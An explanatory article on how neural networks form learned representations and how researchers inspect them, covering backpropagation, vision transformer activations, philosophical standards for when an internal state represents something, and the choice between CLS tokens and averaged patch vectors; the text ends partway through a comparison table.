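# What counts as a learned representation in neural networks, and how to inspect one

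## What a learned representation is

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps produce thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Programmers don't decide what the numbers stand for, but some turn out to correspond to recognisable things, such as the edges in a picture or the faces of dogs, and researchers call these representations.

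"Internal state" is a neutral term for the numbers a network computes between a given input and its output. Whether an internal state also counts as a representation depends on the standard, and some researchers use a stricter one than the textbook standard given below.

### Layers, weights and activations

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole array of numbers that a layer produces.

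After training, a network's weights stay fixed, while its activations are computed anew for each input. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) point out in *Distributed Representations* that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere" in the network, although the weights can re-create them. Each weight helps to store many patterns, so no single place in the network stores a particular item. A trained network with no input has weights that would let it respond to a red cube, but it has no activations that could represent one.

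The weights come from training. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set out the procedure in the form that later work built on. The trainer runs each example through the network and compares each output y with the desired output d. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over all outputs and examples. Working backwards from the output layer, the procedure calculates how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. It then uses gradient descent, moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size. The trainer specifies only the desired outputs. The units between the input and the output, called hidden units, have no targets of their own, so training adjusts their values in whatever way lowers the error.

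Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same shape. The trees gave 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first two items and had to switch on the output unit for the third. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and these units fed into only six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly separated English people from Italian ones, another followed a person's generation, and a third followed the branch of the family. The input did not mark nationality, generation or branch. The network also correctly completed the four facts held out of training. Four facts are a very small test, but the hidden units offer a good explanation of the success, since a fact about an English uncle carries over to his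 Italian counterpart when both produce nearly the same pattern in those units.

### Local and distributed codes

The family-tree network uses a local code for its input, with one unit for each person. Machine-learning researchers call this a one-hot code because only one unit is on at a time. The network's six hidden units form a distributed code, in which each person corresponds to a pattern across all six units and each unit is part of the patterns for many people.

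A distributed code can distinguish the same number of inputs as a one-hot code with fewer units. A one-hot code needs 24 units to distinguish 24 people, but six units that are each on or off have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) explain in *Representation Learning* that, in general, the number of parameters in a one-hot code must grow in proportion to the number of kinds of input it distinguishes, while a distributed code can distinguish exponentially many kinds with the same number of parameters.

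Distributed representations also generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for gorillas and chimpanzees overlap, the same weight changes make it more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, the new fact would apply only to chimpanzees unless the designer added another mechanism.

The drawback is that two things represented at once are hard to keep apart. Suppose a layer has separate groups of units that respond to red, blue, cubes and balls. A picture of a red cube to the left of a blue ball would activate all four groups, and a picture of a blue cube and a red ball would activate them just as much. Recording which property belongs to which object is called binding. Hinton and colleagues discussed the same problem using the example of chimpanzees liking onions, and proposed a separate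 group of units for each role: one for whoever does the liking and another for the thing liked. In the picture, one group would represent the object on the left and another the object on the right. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks do anything like this.

### Designed features and learned ones

Before networks learned their own features, people designed them by hand. For text, they often used word counts, which record how often each word occurs. For images, they might use an edge histogram, which records how many edges run at each angle. Bengio and colleagues called this feature engineering important but labour-intensive, and observed that much of the effort in applied machine learning went into it.

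Word counts and whole-image histograms both lose information about how objects are arranged. "A red cube to the left of a blue ball" and "a blue ball to the left of a red cube" have identical word counts. If the cube and the ball in the picture trade places, a histogram of the whole image hardly changes. An engineer could fix this by counting pairs of words or taking a histogram for each region of the picture, but somebody has to foresee the need.

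Nobody has to specify a learned feature in advance. In a lecture at MIT, Phillip Isola described a well-known study of a network trained to classify photographs, which collected the image patches that most strongly activated each filter. In the first layer, filters responded to edges at particular angles or to the color green. By the third layer, some responded to people, and in deeper layers some responded to dogs' faces. Isola cautioned that the filter for people may only be detecting a round blob above a broader one, which roughly matches the shape of a person.

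The standard machine-learning definition of a representation is based on its usefulness for later tasks. *Representation Learning*, a chapter from an introductory MIT course, defines a representation as a function g that maps data made up of d numbers to k numbers, in a space where tasks such as classification or retrieval become easier. In most textbook cases k is smaller than d, but the definition does not require it. Lange's *What Is Representation Learning?* compares several published definitions, including one by Le-Khac and colleagues that describes a learned mapping from raw input to "a feature vector or tensor". A vector is a list of numbers, and a tensor is an array with any number of axes.

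Lange does not count hand-made features as learned representations. Lange also excludes t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, because it only positions the points it is given and does not produce a function that can be applied to new ones.

People use "representation" more loosely than the definition, to mean either the function or the numbers it returns for one input. The MIT chapter uses the word for activations when it discusses embeddings (vectors that stand for an item, such as an image), and for weights when it discusses reusing a trained network for a new task. From here on, it means the activations, except where a source uses it differently.

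The definition leaves implicit that states containing the same information can allow different operations, depending on their format, the way the information is arranged. *What is representation learning?* (Grosse, 2013) develops this point from the vision scientist David Marr's view that a representation makes certain information explicit so that an algorithm can work on it. Arabic and Roman numerals can express the same number, but only Arabic numerals allow column-by-column addition. Similarly, if a method sorts inputs into numbered clusters, one can only check whether two inputs have the same cluster number. If it maps them to vectors in a suitable space, one can also measure distances between the vectors and add them.

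The textbook definition is easy to meet. Isola told his students that "each layer is a representation of the data", which is fair under this definition even when nobody can say what a single number in the layer stands for.

### One picture through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer in several versions. The Base model has 12 layers and 86 million weights. If its input is the picture of the cube and the ball, at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, it receives 150,528 numbers.

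1. The model cuts the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, called patches. There are 224² / 16² = 196 of them, in a 14 × 14 grid.
2. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix converts them into a vector that also has 768 numbers. The match is a coincidence of the Base model's dimensions.
3. The model puts one extra vector at the front, the class token or CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. There are now 197 positions.
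4. It adds a learned vector to each position to mark where that position lies. Without this step the model would receive the patches as an unordered bag.
5. The 197 vectors pass through the 12 layers. Each layer first mixes information between positions and then processes each position separately, adding the results to what was there before. The array keeps its shape of 197 × 768 throughout.

Step 4 makes only a modest difference to ordinary classification. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left the position vectors out, accuracy on a test with five labelled examples per class fell from 64.2% to 61.4%. Naming the object in a photograph seems to require little knowledge of layout, unlike telling whether the cube is to the left of the ball.

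The mixing in step 5 is attention, the operation at the centre of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. From the vector at each position the model computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key, divides by the square root of their length, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for that position is the sum of all the values, multiplied by those weights. For all positions together:

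Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each layer of the Base model has 12 heads that do this in parallel, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Each head produces a 197 × 197 table of weights, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. A patch on the cube might draw a large share of its update from a patch on the ball, in which case the weight in the cube patch's row and the ball patch's column would be large.

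A single run, or forward pass, leaves all of the following behind:

| Internal state | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Final vector of the class token | 768 | 768 |
| Patch vectors after one layer | 196 × 768 | 150,528 |
| All positions after each of the 12 layers | 12 × 197 × 768 | 1,815,552 |
| Attention weights of one head | 197 × 197 | 38,809 |
| Attention weights of all 144 heads | 144 × 197 × 197 | 5,588,496 |

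The patch vectors contain the same number of values as the original pixels, so the model has not yet compressed the image. One can treat the vectors as a 14 × 14 grid or as an unordered collection of 196 vectors. The values are the same either way, but only the grid shows which patch is to the left of another.

A text transformer processes the sentence "a red cube to the left of a blue ball" in much the same way. If each of the ten words counts as one token, a transformer with the same dimensions has a 10 × 768 array after each layer, and each head produces a 10 × 10 table.

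### Choosing the state to inspect

Dosovitskiy and colleagues called the final vector of the class token "the representation" of the picture, a convention they took from text models. When they first tried averaging the patch vectors instead, the model performed very badly because the learning rate, the size of the training steps, was poorly chosen. With a suitable learning rate, averaging worked about as well as using the class token.

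For other purposes, the choice can decide the result. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) studies SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, with its weights frozen. SigLIP produces 729 patch vectors of 1,152 numbers for each picture. Each picture showed one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other shapes. A small classifier had to name the target's colour and shape together. It scored only if it was right on both the original picture and an edited one in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object, which kept the scene's overall colours and shapes the same. Guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

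The classifier scored 3.5% when it used the average of all the patch vectors, and 93.5% when it used a weighted average, with weights learned to favour useful patches. It scored 99.3% when the researchers pointed it to the patches covering the target. Every version scored at least 99.6% when the target appeared alone on a white background.

Averaging accounts for much of the gap. If an edit changes M of the N patch vectors and hardly affects the rest, the average moves by only M/N of the typical change in those M. For four patches out of 729, that is about half a percent, and every other object in the scene adds its own variation. The patch vectors show that SigLIP does bind colour to shape in a crowded scene, but someone who tested only the averaged vector from the same forward pass could have concluded that it doesn't.

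Conventions for choosing the representation differ, even within a single study. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) used the class token from two encoders and the average of the patch vectors from two others, partly because one encoder's training had never directly optimised its class token. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) used the class token for vision transformers but the state at a single word position for language models. The same choice arises in brain research. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used vision transformers to predict the electrical brain activity of people looking at photographs, and the predictions were weaker when the patch vectors were pooled into one.

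The choice of layer also matters. The best layer is often an intermediate one, even though the last has had the most processing. In language models, *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, with average gains from 2% to 16%. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) found that the best general-purpose embeddings in an image and video model were in the middle of the network. But when *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) compared video and multimodal models, the best layer varied with the model and the task, and Qwen3-VL, which its developers had trained specifically to produce embeddings, did best at its final layer. A model trained for some other output may have its most reusable state earlier, before the last layers adapt it to that output.

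## When an internal state counts as a representation

Under the textbook definition, any layer of any network represents its input. That is enough for engineers who want to compare layers, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether a vision model represents colour, or whether it got a picture wrong because it misidentified a colour. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed stricter standards. The same measurements can meet one of these standards but not another, so a researcher needs to choose a standard before inspecting a network.

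Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is whatever inside the network does the representing, such as one unit's activation or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as the colour red. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for researchers who study the insides of AI models, points out that these researchers use the word "feature" for both, so a feature may be a curve in a picture or the unit that detects it. The question of which layer contains the curve detectors is about vehicles, while the question of whether a model represents dogs or only fluffy things is about content.

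### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the standards into three levels. They do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on in a way that isn't coincidental. Any non-constant function of the input qualifies. This definition lets machine-learning researchers study the mathematical properties of a layer, such as whether it keeps everything relevant to a task and discards the rest, without first arguing about the word "representation". But it is so permissive that a person's heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight.

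At Level 1, a state can't count as wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, even though their internal states carry as much information about its location as anyone else's. Level 1 also doesn't single out one thing that a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, so their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small pieces of texture, and at Level 1 they represent all of these.

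Level 2 requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. The retina is the standard example of useful information in an unusable format. Its output must contain enough information to identify an object, since the rest of the brain does so from that output, but a simple decoder cannot extract it. Researchers usually take "simple" to mean linear, meaning the decoder only computes weighted sums of the activations. By that test, later visual areas represent what an object is, but the retina does not.

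This also explains the purpose of the intermediate stages. They cannot add information about the input, but they can increase how much of it a simple decoder can read.

Whether information is usable depends on what is using it. Baker and colleagues note that each person's brain contains a decoder complicated enough for that person's retina. One could therefore say that the retina represents objects only for its owner, much as an encrypted file represents its contents only for those who have the key.

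At Level 2, a representation can be wrong. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, responded to outlets in exactly the same way. (The measured responses differ somewhat, but Baker and colleagues ignore this for the sake of argument.) At Level 1, the response represents "a face or an outlet" and is correct both times. At Level 2, a researcher can propose that the region's task is to identify other people, which makes its response to an outlet a misrepresentation.

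At Level 2, the researcher supplies both the task and the decoder, so two researchers who assume different tasks may attribute different contents to the same state, and Level 2 gives no way to decide between them. A state can also be relevant and easy to decode without affecting anything. In one image classifier trained only to name categories, linear decoders could recover an object's pose from the middle layers, though not from the input or output. This shows that pose is available in those layers, but not that the classifier uses it. Similarly, in the SigLIP experiment described earlier, a small classifier recovered pairs of colour and shape from the patch vectors, but this doesn't show that the model uses those pairs.

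Level 3 requires that the state be used, meaning that it influences behaviour or later processing in a way that fits its supposed content. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction. At Level 3, only the parts that contribute to the judgement count as representing direction. The evidence that the face area meets Level 3 is that electrical stimulation makes people see face-like images, and that damage impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. The equivalent test for a language model is to change an internal state and see whether the output changes as predicted.

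Such evidence is hard to get in brains and easier to get in artificial networks, but it can leave the content unsettled. Scientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and drives the frog to catch prey, but they still disagree about whether the content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that will only matter later. For example, someone who memorises a foreign phrase by sound has stored a pattern that does very little until they learn the language.

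Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, asking which level they think at and which they publish at. Some said they publish at a lower level than they think at, and none said they publish at a higher one. An author who writes "represents" may therefore mean something stronger than the published evidence supports.

### Turning the standards into tests

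Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* converts ideas from philosophy into experiments on language models. The researcher first divides the network at some layer. The part below turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the part above turns h(s) into an output. The researcher also chooses a task D, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, and a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

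The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, h(D), meaning the vectors for all the inputs in the task. A single vector is informative only in comparison with the others that could have occurred. Harding proposes that the pattern represents Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for a vector to be wrong about Z.

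The test for information is to train a probe, a small model that predicts Z from h(s), and check it on new inputs. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a small error guarantees a large amount of information. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A bad probe shows much less, because a better one might succeed.

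An ablation tests whether the system uses information about Z. The researcher edits the vector so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties barely change their predictions. If the output gets worse in a way that fits Z, the system was using that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. After an edit that removes number, the two should be about equally likely. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output might be worse, but it would still agree with a singular subject, so the edit would have damaged something other than number.

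Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the vector until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word.

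It is difficult to edit one property in a vector without changing others. A vector carries information about many properties, some of them correlated, and nobody can train a probe for every one. Researchers also don't know exactly how later layers use the vector, so an edit that changes one probe's output may not affect those layers. Harding recommends training several plausible probes and treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate.

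Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to making the task part of the definition. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. It would be odd to call it a map only relative to the first trip. Yetman proposes four conditions instead:

1. The state carries information about a feature.
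2. The system is able to exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Together these are enough for representation, although Yetman takes no position on whether all four are necessary.

The objection seems right about how to word a general claim, but it matters less for the experiments, which always use a particular set of inputs. If a researcher finds by ablation that a model uses number to choose verbs, that result alone supports only a claim about verbs. The researcher can then repeat the ablation on a pronoun task. If it also impairs the model's choice of pronouns, there is some support for saying that the model represents number in general.

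Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether it serves its user well. A driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly, while someone who misaligns an accurate map with the compass will get lost. The highway example counts against Harding's test more than against the criterion itself. The map is wrong about side streets, but correcting them would not improve this driver's route, so the test would miss the error.

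### Why correlation does not fix content

In 1987, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem for any theory on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a state that occurs when an animal or machine sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. On such a theory, the state means "a dog, or a horse in poor light". That is true of the horse, so the system made no mistake, even though we would normally say it mistook the horse for a dog. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the term for a statement joined by "or". Electrical outlets seen as faces raise the same problem.

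Correlation also fails to settle which link in a causal chain a state represents. A dog affects a visual system only through reflected light and the image it forms on the retina, or through pixel values in a vision model. The state correlates with these as well as with the dog, so correlation gives no reason to choose the dog as the content instead of the pixels.

Better experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine looking for a brain response to the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Experimenters can separate the two by including a variety that can be green when ripe. If apples of the same colour then produce the same response whether or not they are ripe, the response was to colour.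 Someone testing a network for a representation of red should likewise vary the shape, lighting and background.

Changing the test pictures cannot solve Fodor's problem, because the horse does cause the state. With more data, we could describe the correlation more precisely, but we still could not tell which causes are mistakes. Landau and Keren apply this point to the claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. They argue that similarity between two models' states does not establish what either model represents.

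### Whether training can supply a function

The most influential reply, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that its function comes from its history. If evolution preserved a state because it helped animals respond to dogs, then the state represents dogs, and it is in error when a horse triggers it, even if this happens often.

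Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment challenges the historical theory of content. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a person. The copy has the same internal organisation as the original but no history, so according to the theory its states have no content. Language models did not evolve either, which would seem to rule out content in their states as well.

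Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But in his theory functions can also come from learning, so the states acquire content as Swampman interacts with the world and feedback stabilises successful behaviour. Gradient descent could plausibly provide such functions. If a classifier was penalised during training for calling photographs of horses dogs, then it makes an error by that standard when it calls a horse in poor light a dog. The machine equivalent of Swampman would be a set of random weights that happened to match those of a trained network. It would produce the same outputs, but on Shea's account its states would not yet represent anything.

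Applying this to current models is not straightforward. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether to count in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Harding avoids the issue by having the researcher specify the task.

Training also sets targets only for the outputs, so a researcher still has to show what a hidden state contributes. The training history can be ambiguous too. If every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, training would reward both a state that tracks dogs and one that tracks grass. The frog example raises much the same difficulty.

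Researchers disagree about how far existing models meet these requirements. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that large language models satisfy key conditions from several kinds of theory, including those based on function. Landau and Keren agree that learning could provide functions, but want researchers to identify the particular vehicles and show how later parts of the model use them. Landau and Keren's position is more useful for inspection, because a general argument that a model has representations does not establish what a given state represents.

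### When a format belongs to the network

Researchers also make claims about the form of a representation, for example that it is a grid, a tree or a map. People can describe the same array of numbers in many ways, so the form may belong to the network or only to the analyst's description. Familiar comparisons are a poor guide to which is true. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* warns that analogies with pictures, maps and sentences often mislead people who study the formats used in thought.

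In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes a representation's medium from its format. The medium depends on how the vehicles, the states that carry content, can vary. The format depends on which of these variations the system's operations respond to when they use the vehicles to represent. For example, a vector of 768 numbers can vary in 768 independent ways. If some of these variations have no effect on the later layers, they belong to the medium but not to the format.

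The same applies to relations between states. For Mallory, the distance between two vectors represents a relation between two things only if some operation uses that distance. Attention is such an operation, because it takes dot products between vectors computed from different positions. A recurrent network, which is an older design, compresses a sentence into a single hidden vector as it processes the words. Mallory argues that this network has no operation for comparing two words' embeddings, so the relations between those embeddings represent nothing in it.

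The analyst, not the model, arranges a vision transformer's patch vectors in a grid. Attention does not depend on the order of the vectors, so once the model has added its position vectors, shuffling them would leave the final class token unchanged. Any information about layout that the model uses is inside the vectors, where it can affect the queries and keys.

The distance between two photographs' final vectors is a similar case. An ordinary classifier processes each photograph in a separate run and never compares them, so by Mallory's standard the distance represents nothing. It does represent something in a search engine that ranks pictures by distance. The arrangement of the vectors may still be useful in the classifier. Shea (2023) calls representations organised when similar states stand for similar contents, as when similar firing rates represent similar numbers of items. Such organisation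 can make computation easier even if the relations between the states represent nothing.

In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley instead requires that the mapping between a representation and what it represents preserve the natural order of the quantities. In a liquid thermometer, a taller column stands for a higher temperature. Several temperatures may share one height, but a higher temperature must never produce a shorter column. A photograph preserves order in the same way, but across two dimensions of space. Maps and other structural representations also preserve order, so Maley regards them as the same kind of representation as the thermometer.

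Maley treats what a system does with a representation as separate from whether it has one. A simple wind gauge and the Norden bombsight both contain an analog representation of wind speed, although the gauge does almost nothing with it and the bombsight used thousands of moving parts to calculate when to release a bomb. Mallory, who previously required a stricter one-to-one match, accepts Maley's point about preserving order but still holds that a structure is not a structural representation if nothing operates on it.

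The disagreement is smaller than it looks for anyone inspecting a network. Maley assumes that something is already a representation and asks only what kind it is. Tracking a quantity isn't enough to make something a representation, since a statue in Maley's office warms and cools with the air without representing the air's temperature. Maley agrees that researchers need independent evidence that a state in a neural network is a representation, including evidence of its downstream effects. If someone finds that the states for different colours form a ring like a colour wheel, the ring is a candidate representation on either view, and the next step is to find out what the network does with it.

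### A state that contains "red" but is never read

Suppose a small network sorts pictures into cubes and balls. One of its layers has two activations. The first, h₁, is +1 for a cube and −1 for a ball. The second, h₂, is 1 if the object is red and 0 if it is not. The output is

y = 3h₁ + 0·h₂,

and the network answers "cube" if y is positive. A probe that reads h₂ will identify red objects every time. For a red cube, y is 3. If a researcher changes h₂ from 1 to 0, y is still 3, and the same holds for every other picture.

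Something similar could easily happen in a transformer. Each layer adds its results to what was there before, so information from an early layer can remain in later ones that don't use it. Pohl and colleagues give a biological version in their apple example, where a brain area picks up activity from its neighbour but has no role in processing ripeness.

| Standard | Does h₂ represent red? | Reason |
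|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yes | h₂ depends on whether the object is red. |
| Level 2 | Depends on the assumed task | A linear probe can read h₂, but colour is irrelevant to sorting shapes. |
| Level 3 | No | Changing h₂ has no effect. |
| Harding's criteria | No | h₂ passes the information test, but ablating it does not make the output worse. |
| Yetman's conditions | Not established | h₂ plays no role in behaviour, though the conditions may not all be necessary. |
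| Function | Not from this task | Sorting shapes gives h₂ no job, but earlier training might have. |
| Mallory's distinction | In the medium, not the format | The layer can vary in colour, but no operation responds to it. |

Whether h₂ has the function of representing red depends on the layer's training history. If engineers first trained the layer to name colours and later replaced the output with one for shapes, h₂ would have a history of successful use. Under a theory that relies on history, h₂ could then still represent red, although nothing uses it any more.

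Whether a state counts as a representation also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Baker and colleagues allow a state's user to be outside the system that produces it, as when a security device identifies people by their brain waves. If an engineer attached a new output to h₂ to name colours, the enlarged system would use h₂, which would then represent red at Level 3, even though its value for each picture had not changed.

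## What vision and language researchers take the representation to be

A forward pass produces far more numbers than anyone can study at once, so researchers follow conventions about which ones to extract. Vision researchers usually take either one vector for the whole image or a grid of vectors for its regions. Language researchers usually take one vector per token, and if they want a single vector for a sentence, they have to decide where to take it from. These conventions come partly from each field's data and partly from its tests.

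In both fields, "the representation" usually means a pattern of activations that helps the system do something. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this the functional sense of the word. It differs from the sense common in the philosophy of science, where a model represents something by resembling or corresponding to it. Vision researchers also use the word for the format of a system's inputs and outputs. In their Stanford lecture *Representation & Representation Learning*, Savarese and Bohg (2025) apply it to depth images, clouds of 3D points and an object's pose (its position and orientation).

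### Discrete tokens and continuous pixels

Text arrives already divided into units. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats it as a sequence of discrete tokens x₁, …, x_T, and defines the goal of a language model as estimating the probability of the whole sequence. That probability is a product of predictions, each about the next token:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Every token therefore supplies a training target without human labeling. To predict well, the model needs a state at each position that carries the relevant information from the text so far, which makes that state an obvious choice for researchers to extract.

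A pixel is only a colour at a point, and an object can cover ten pixels or ten thousand, so an image doesn't come divided into meaningful units. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) say in *DINOv3*, a report on a family of vision models from Meta, that label-free training is harder in vision than in language because images are continuous. Vision researchers had to invent training tasks, such as working out where one patch lies relative to another, putting shuffled patches back in order, colouring in a grey picture or filling in a missing region. The last of these looks most like predicting a missing word, but Savarese and Bohg point out that a network may be able to fill in a small gap without any high-level understanding, whereas hiding most of the picture encourages it to learn what the picture shows.

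Another approach is to alter a picture and train the network to give matching outputs for the different versions, as the DINO models do. The choice of alterations affects what the vector leaves out. For *Perception Encoder*, Meta's researchers trained a model to match pictures with captions, and randomly cropped the pictures, changed their brightness and flipped them left to right. When pictures containing writing were mirrored, the finished model became only 0.1 percentage points worse at matching them to their captions, while an older model, InternVL-C, became 4.5 points worse. Most captions stay true when a picture is flipped, but a flipped picture of a red cube to the left of a blue ball would keep a caption that was now false. Language researchers have no equally easy way to alter a sentence, since reversing "cats chase dogs" changes what it means.

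### From scene descriptions to one vector per image

An older ideal in vision was an explicit description of the scene, which fits Marr's view that a representation makes certain information explicit for an algorithm to use. For the picture of the cube and the ball, such a description would list two objects, each with a shape, a colour and a position, and a simple program could then check which was further left. Robotics researchers still hold this ideal. In Savarese and Bohg's examples, a self-driving car needs the pose, size and type of each object around it, and a robot arm needs an object's pose and a record of which pixels something else is blocking.

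Getting from pixels to the description is the hard part, and learned features have largely replaced hand-designed ones for this step. Grosse observed that machine-learning researchers accept messier representations than Marr's if these correlate well enough with properties of the world to be useful.

If nobody can interpret the numbers directly, researchers can judge them by how useful they are for other tasks. The usual test is transfer, in which researchers train a network on a large dataset, then attach a new output and train on a smaller dataset for a different task. They can freeze the original weights or let them change, which they call fine-tuning. Freezing gives better evidence about the original representation, because fine-tuning can create new features.

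The most common frozen test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *CanViT* (2026) uses a typical procedure to test five DINOv3 models. The researchers fed in pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, which gave 1,024 patches each, but trained a linear classifier on only the CLS token from the last layer. All five classifiers matched or beat the best accuracy DINOv3's developers had reported on one version of the test.

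Storage is one practical reason to keep a single vector per picture. With 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the CLS vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures take about 4 gigabytes, while the patch vectors would take about 4 terabytes.

The score also depends on the classifier. *Perception Encoder*'s largest model, with its weights frozen, scored 86.8% on ImageNet when the researchers labelled each picture by its nearest neighbours, 89.5% with a linear classifier and 89.8% with a classifier that used attention. These scores are weak evidence of how well the model represents layout, since a vector can identify a photograph of a dog without recording where in the picture the dog is.

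### Feature maps and patch vectors

Other tasks need information about particular parts of the image. Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, and depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance. For these tasks, researchers use a spatial feature map, which is a grid with a vector at each location. Convolutional networks, the standard design before vision transformers, naturally produce such maps because they apply the same small filters across the whole image. With a vision transformer, researchers arrange the patch vectors in a grid that matches the patches' positions in the image.

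Siméoni and colleagues tested the patch vectors by training a linear layer to assign each one a category. They scored the layer by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover, and averaged the score over categories.

A network can improve on the ImageNet test while getting worse on this one. As Siméoni and colleagues trained their largest model, with 7 billion weights, its ImageNet accuracy from the CLS token kept rising, but its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 training steps and ended below its early level. The patch vectors had gradually become more similar to the CLS vector, and so less specific to their own part of the picture.

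The remedy, called Gram anchoring, adds a term to the training error:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The rows of X_S are the current patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and those of X_G are the patch vectors from a version of the model from before the damage. Each product gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The vectors can change freely as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. Tracking only the CLS token would have missed both the damage and the repair. In the best version, the score on the ADE20k segmentation test rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%.

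Vision transformers also tend to use some patch positions for information about the whole image, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains, so the vectors at those positions contain less information about their own patches. Developers now often add extra positions, called register tokens, to hold this information. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) therefore distinguishes three kinds of token in DINOv3: CLS, register and patch. An average of the patch vectors should exclude the register tokens.

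### CLS token or averaged patches

Researchers who want one vector per image usually choose between the CLS token and the average of the patch vectors. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) compared the two in DINOv3 Base in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They used 10,000 computer-drawn scenes in each of two styles, with four people and two animals per scene, and trained linear models to predict each figure's position. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in position that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

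| | CLS token | Averaged patches |
|---|---|---|
| Small animals | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Large figures | 0.89 | 0.77 |
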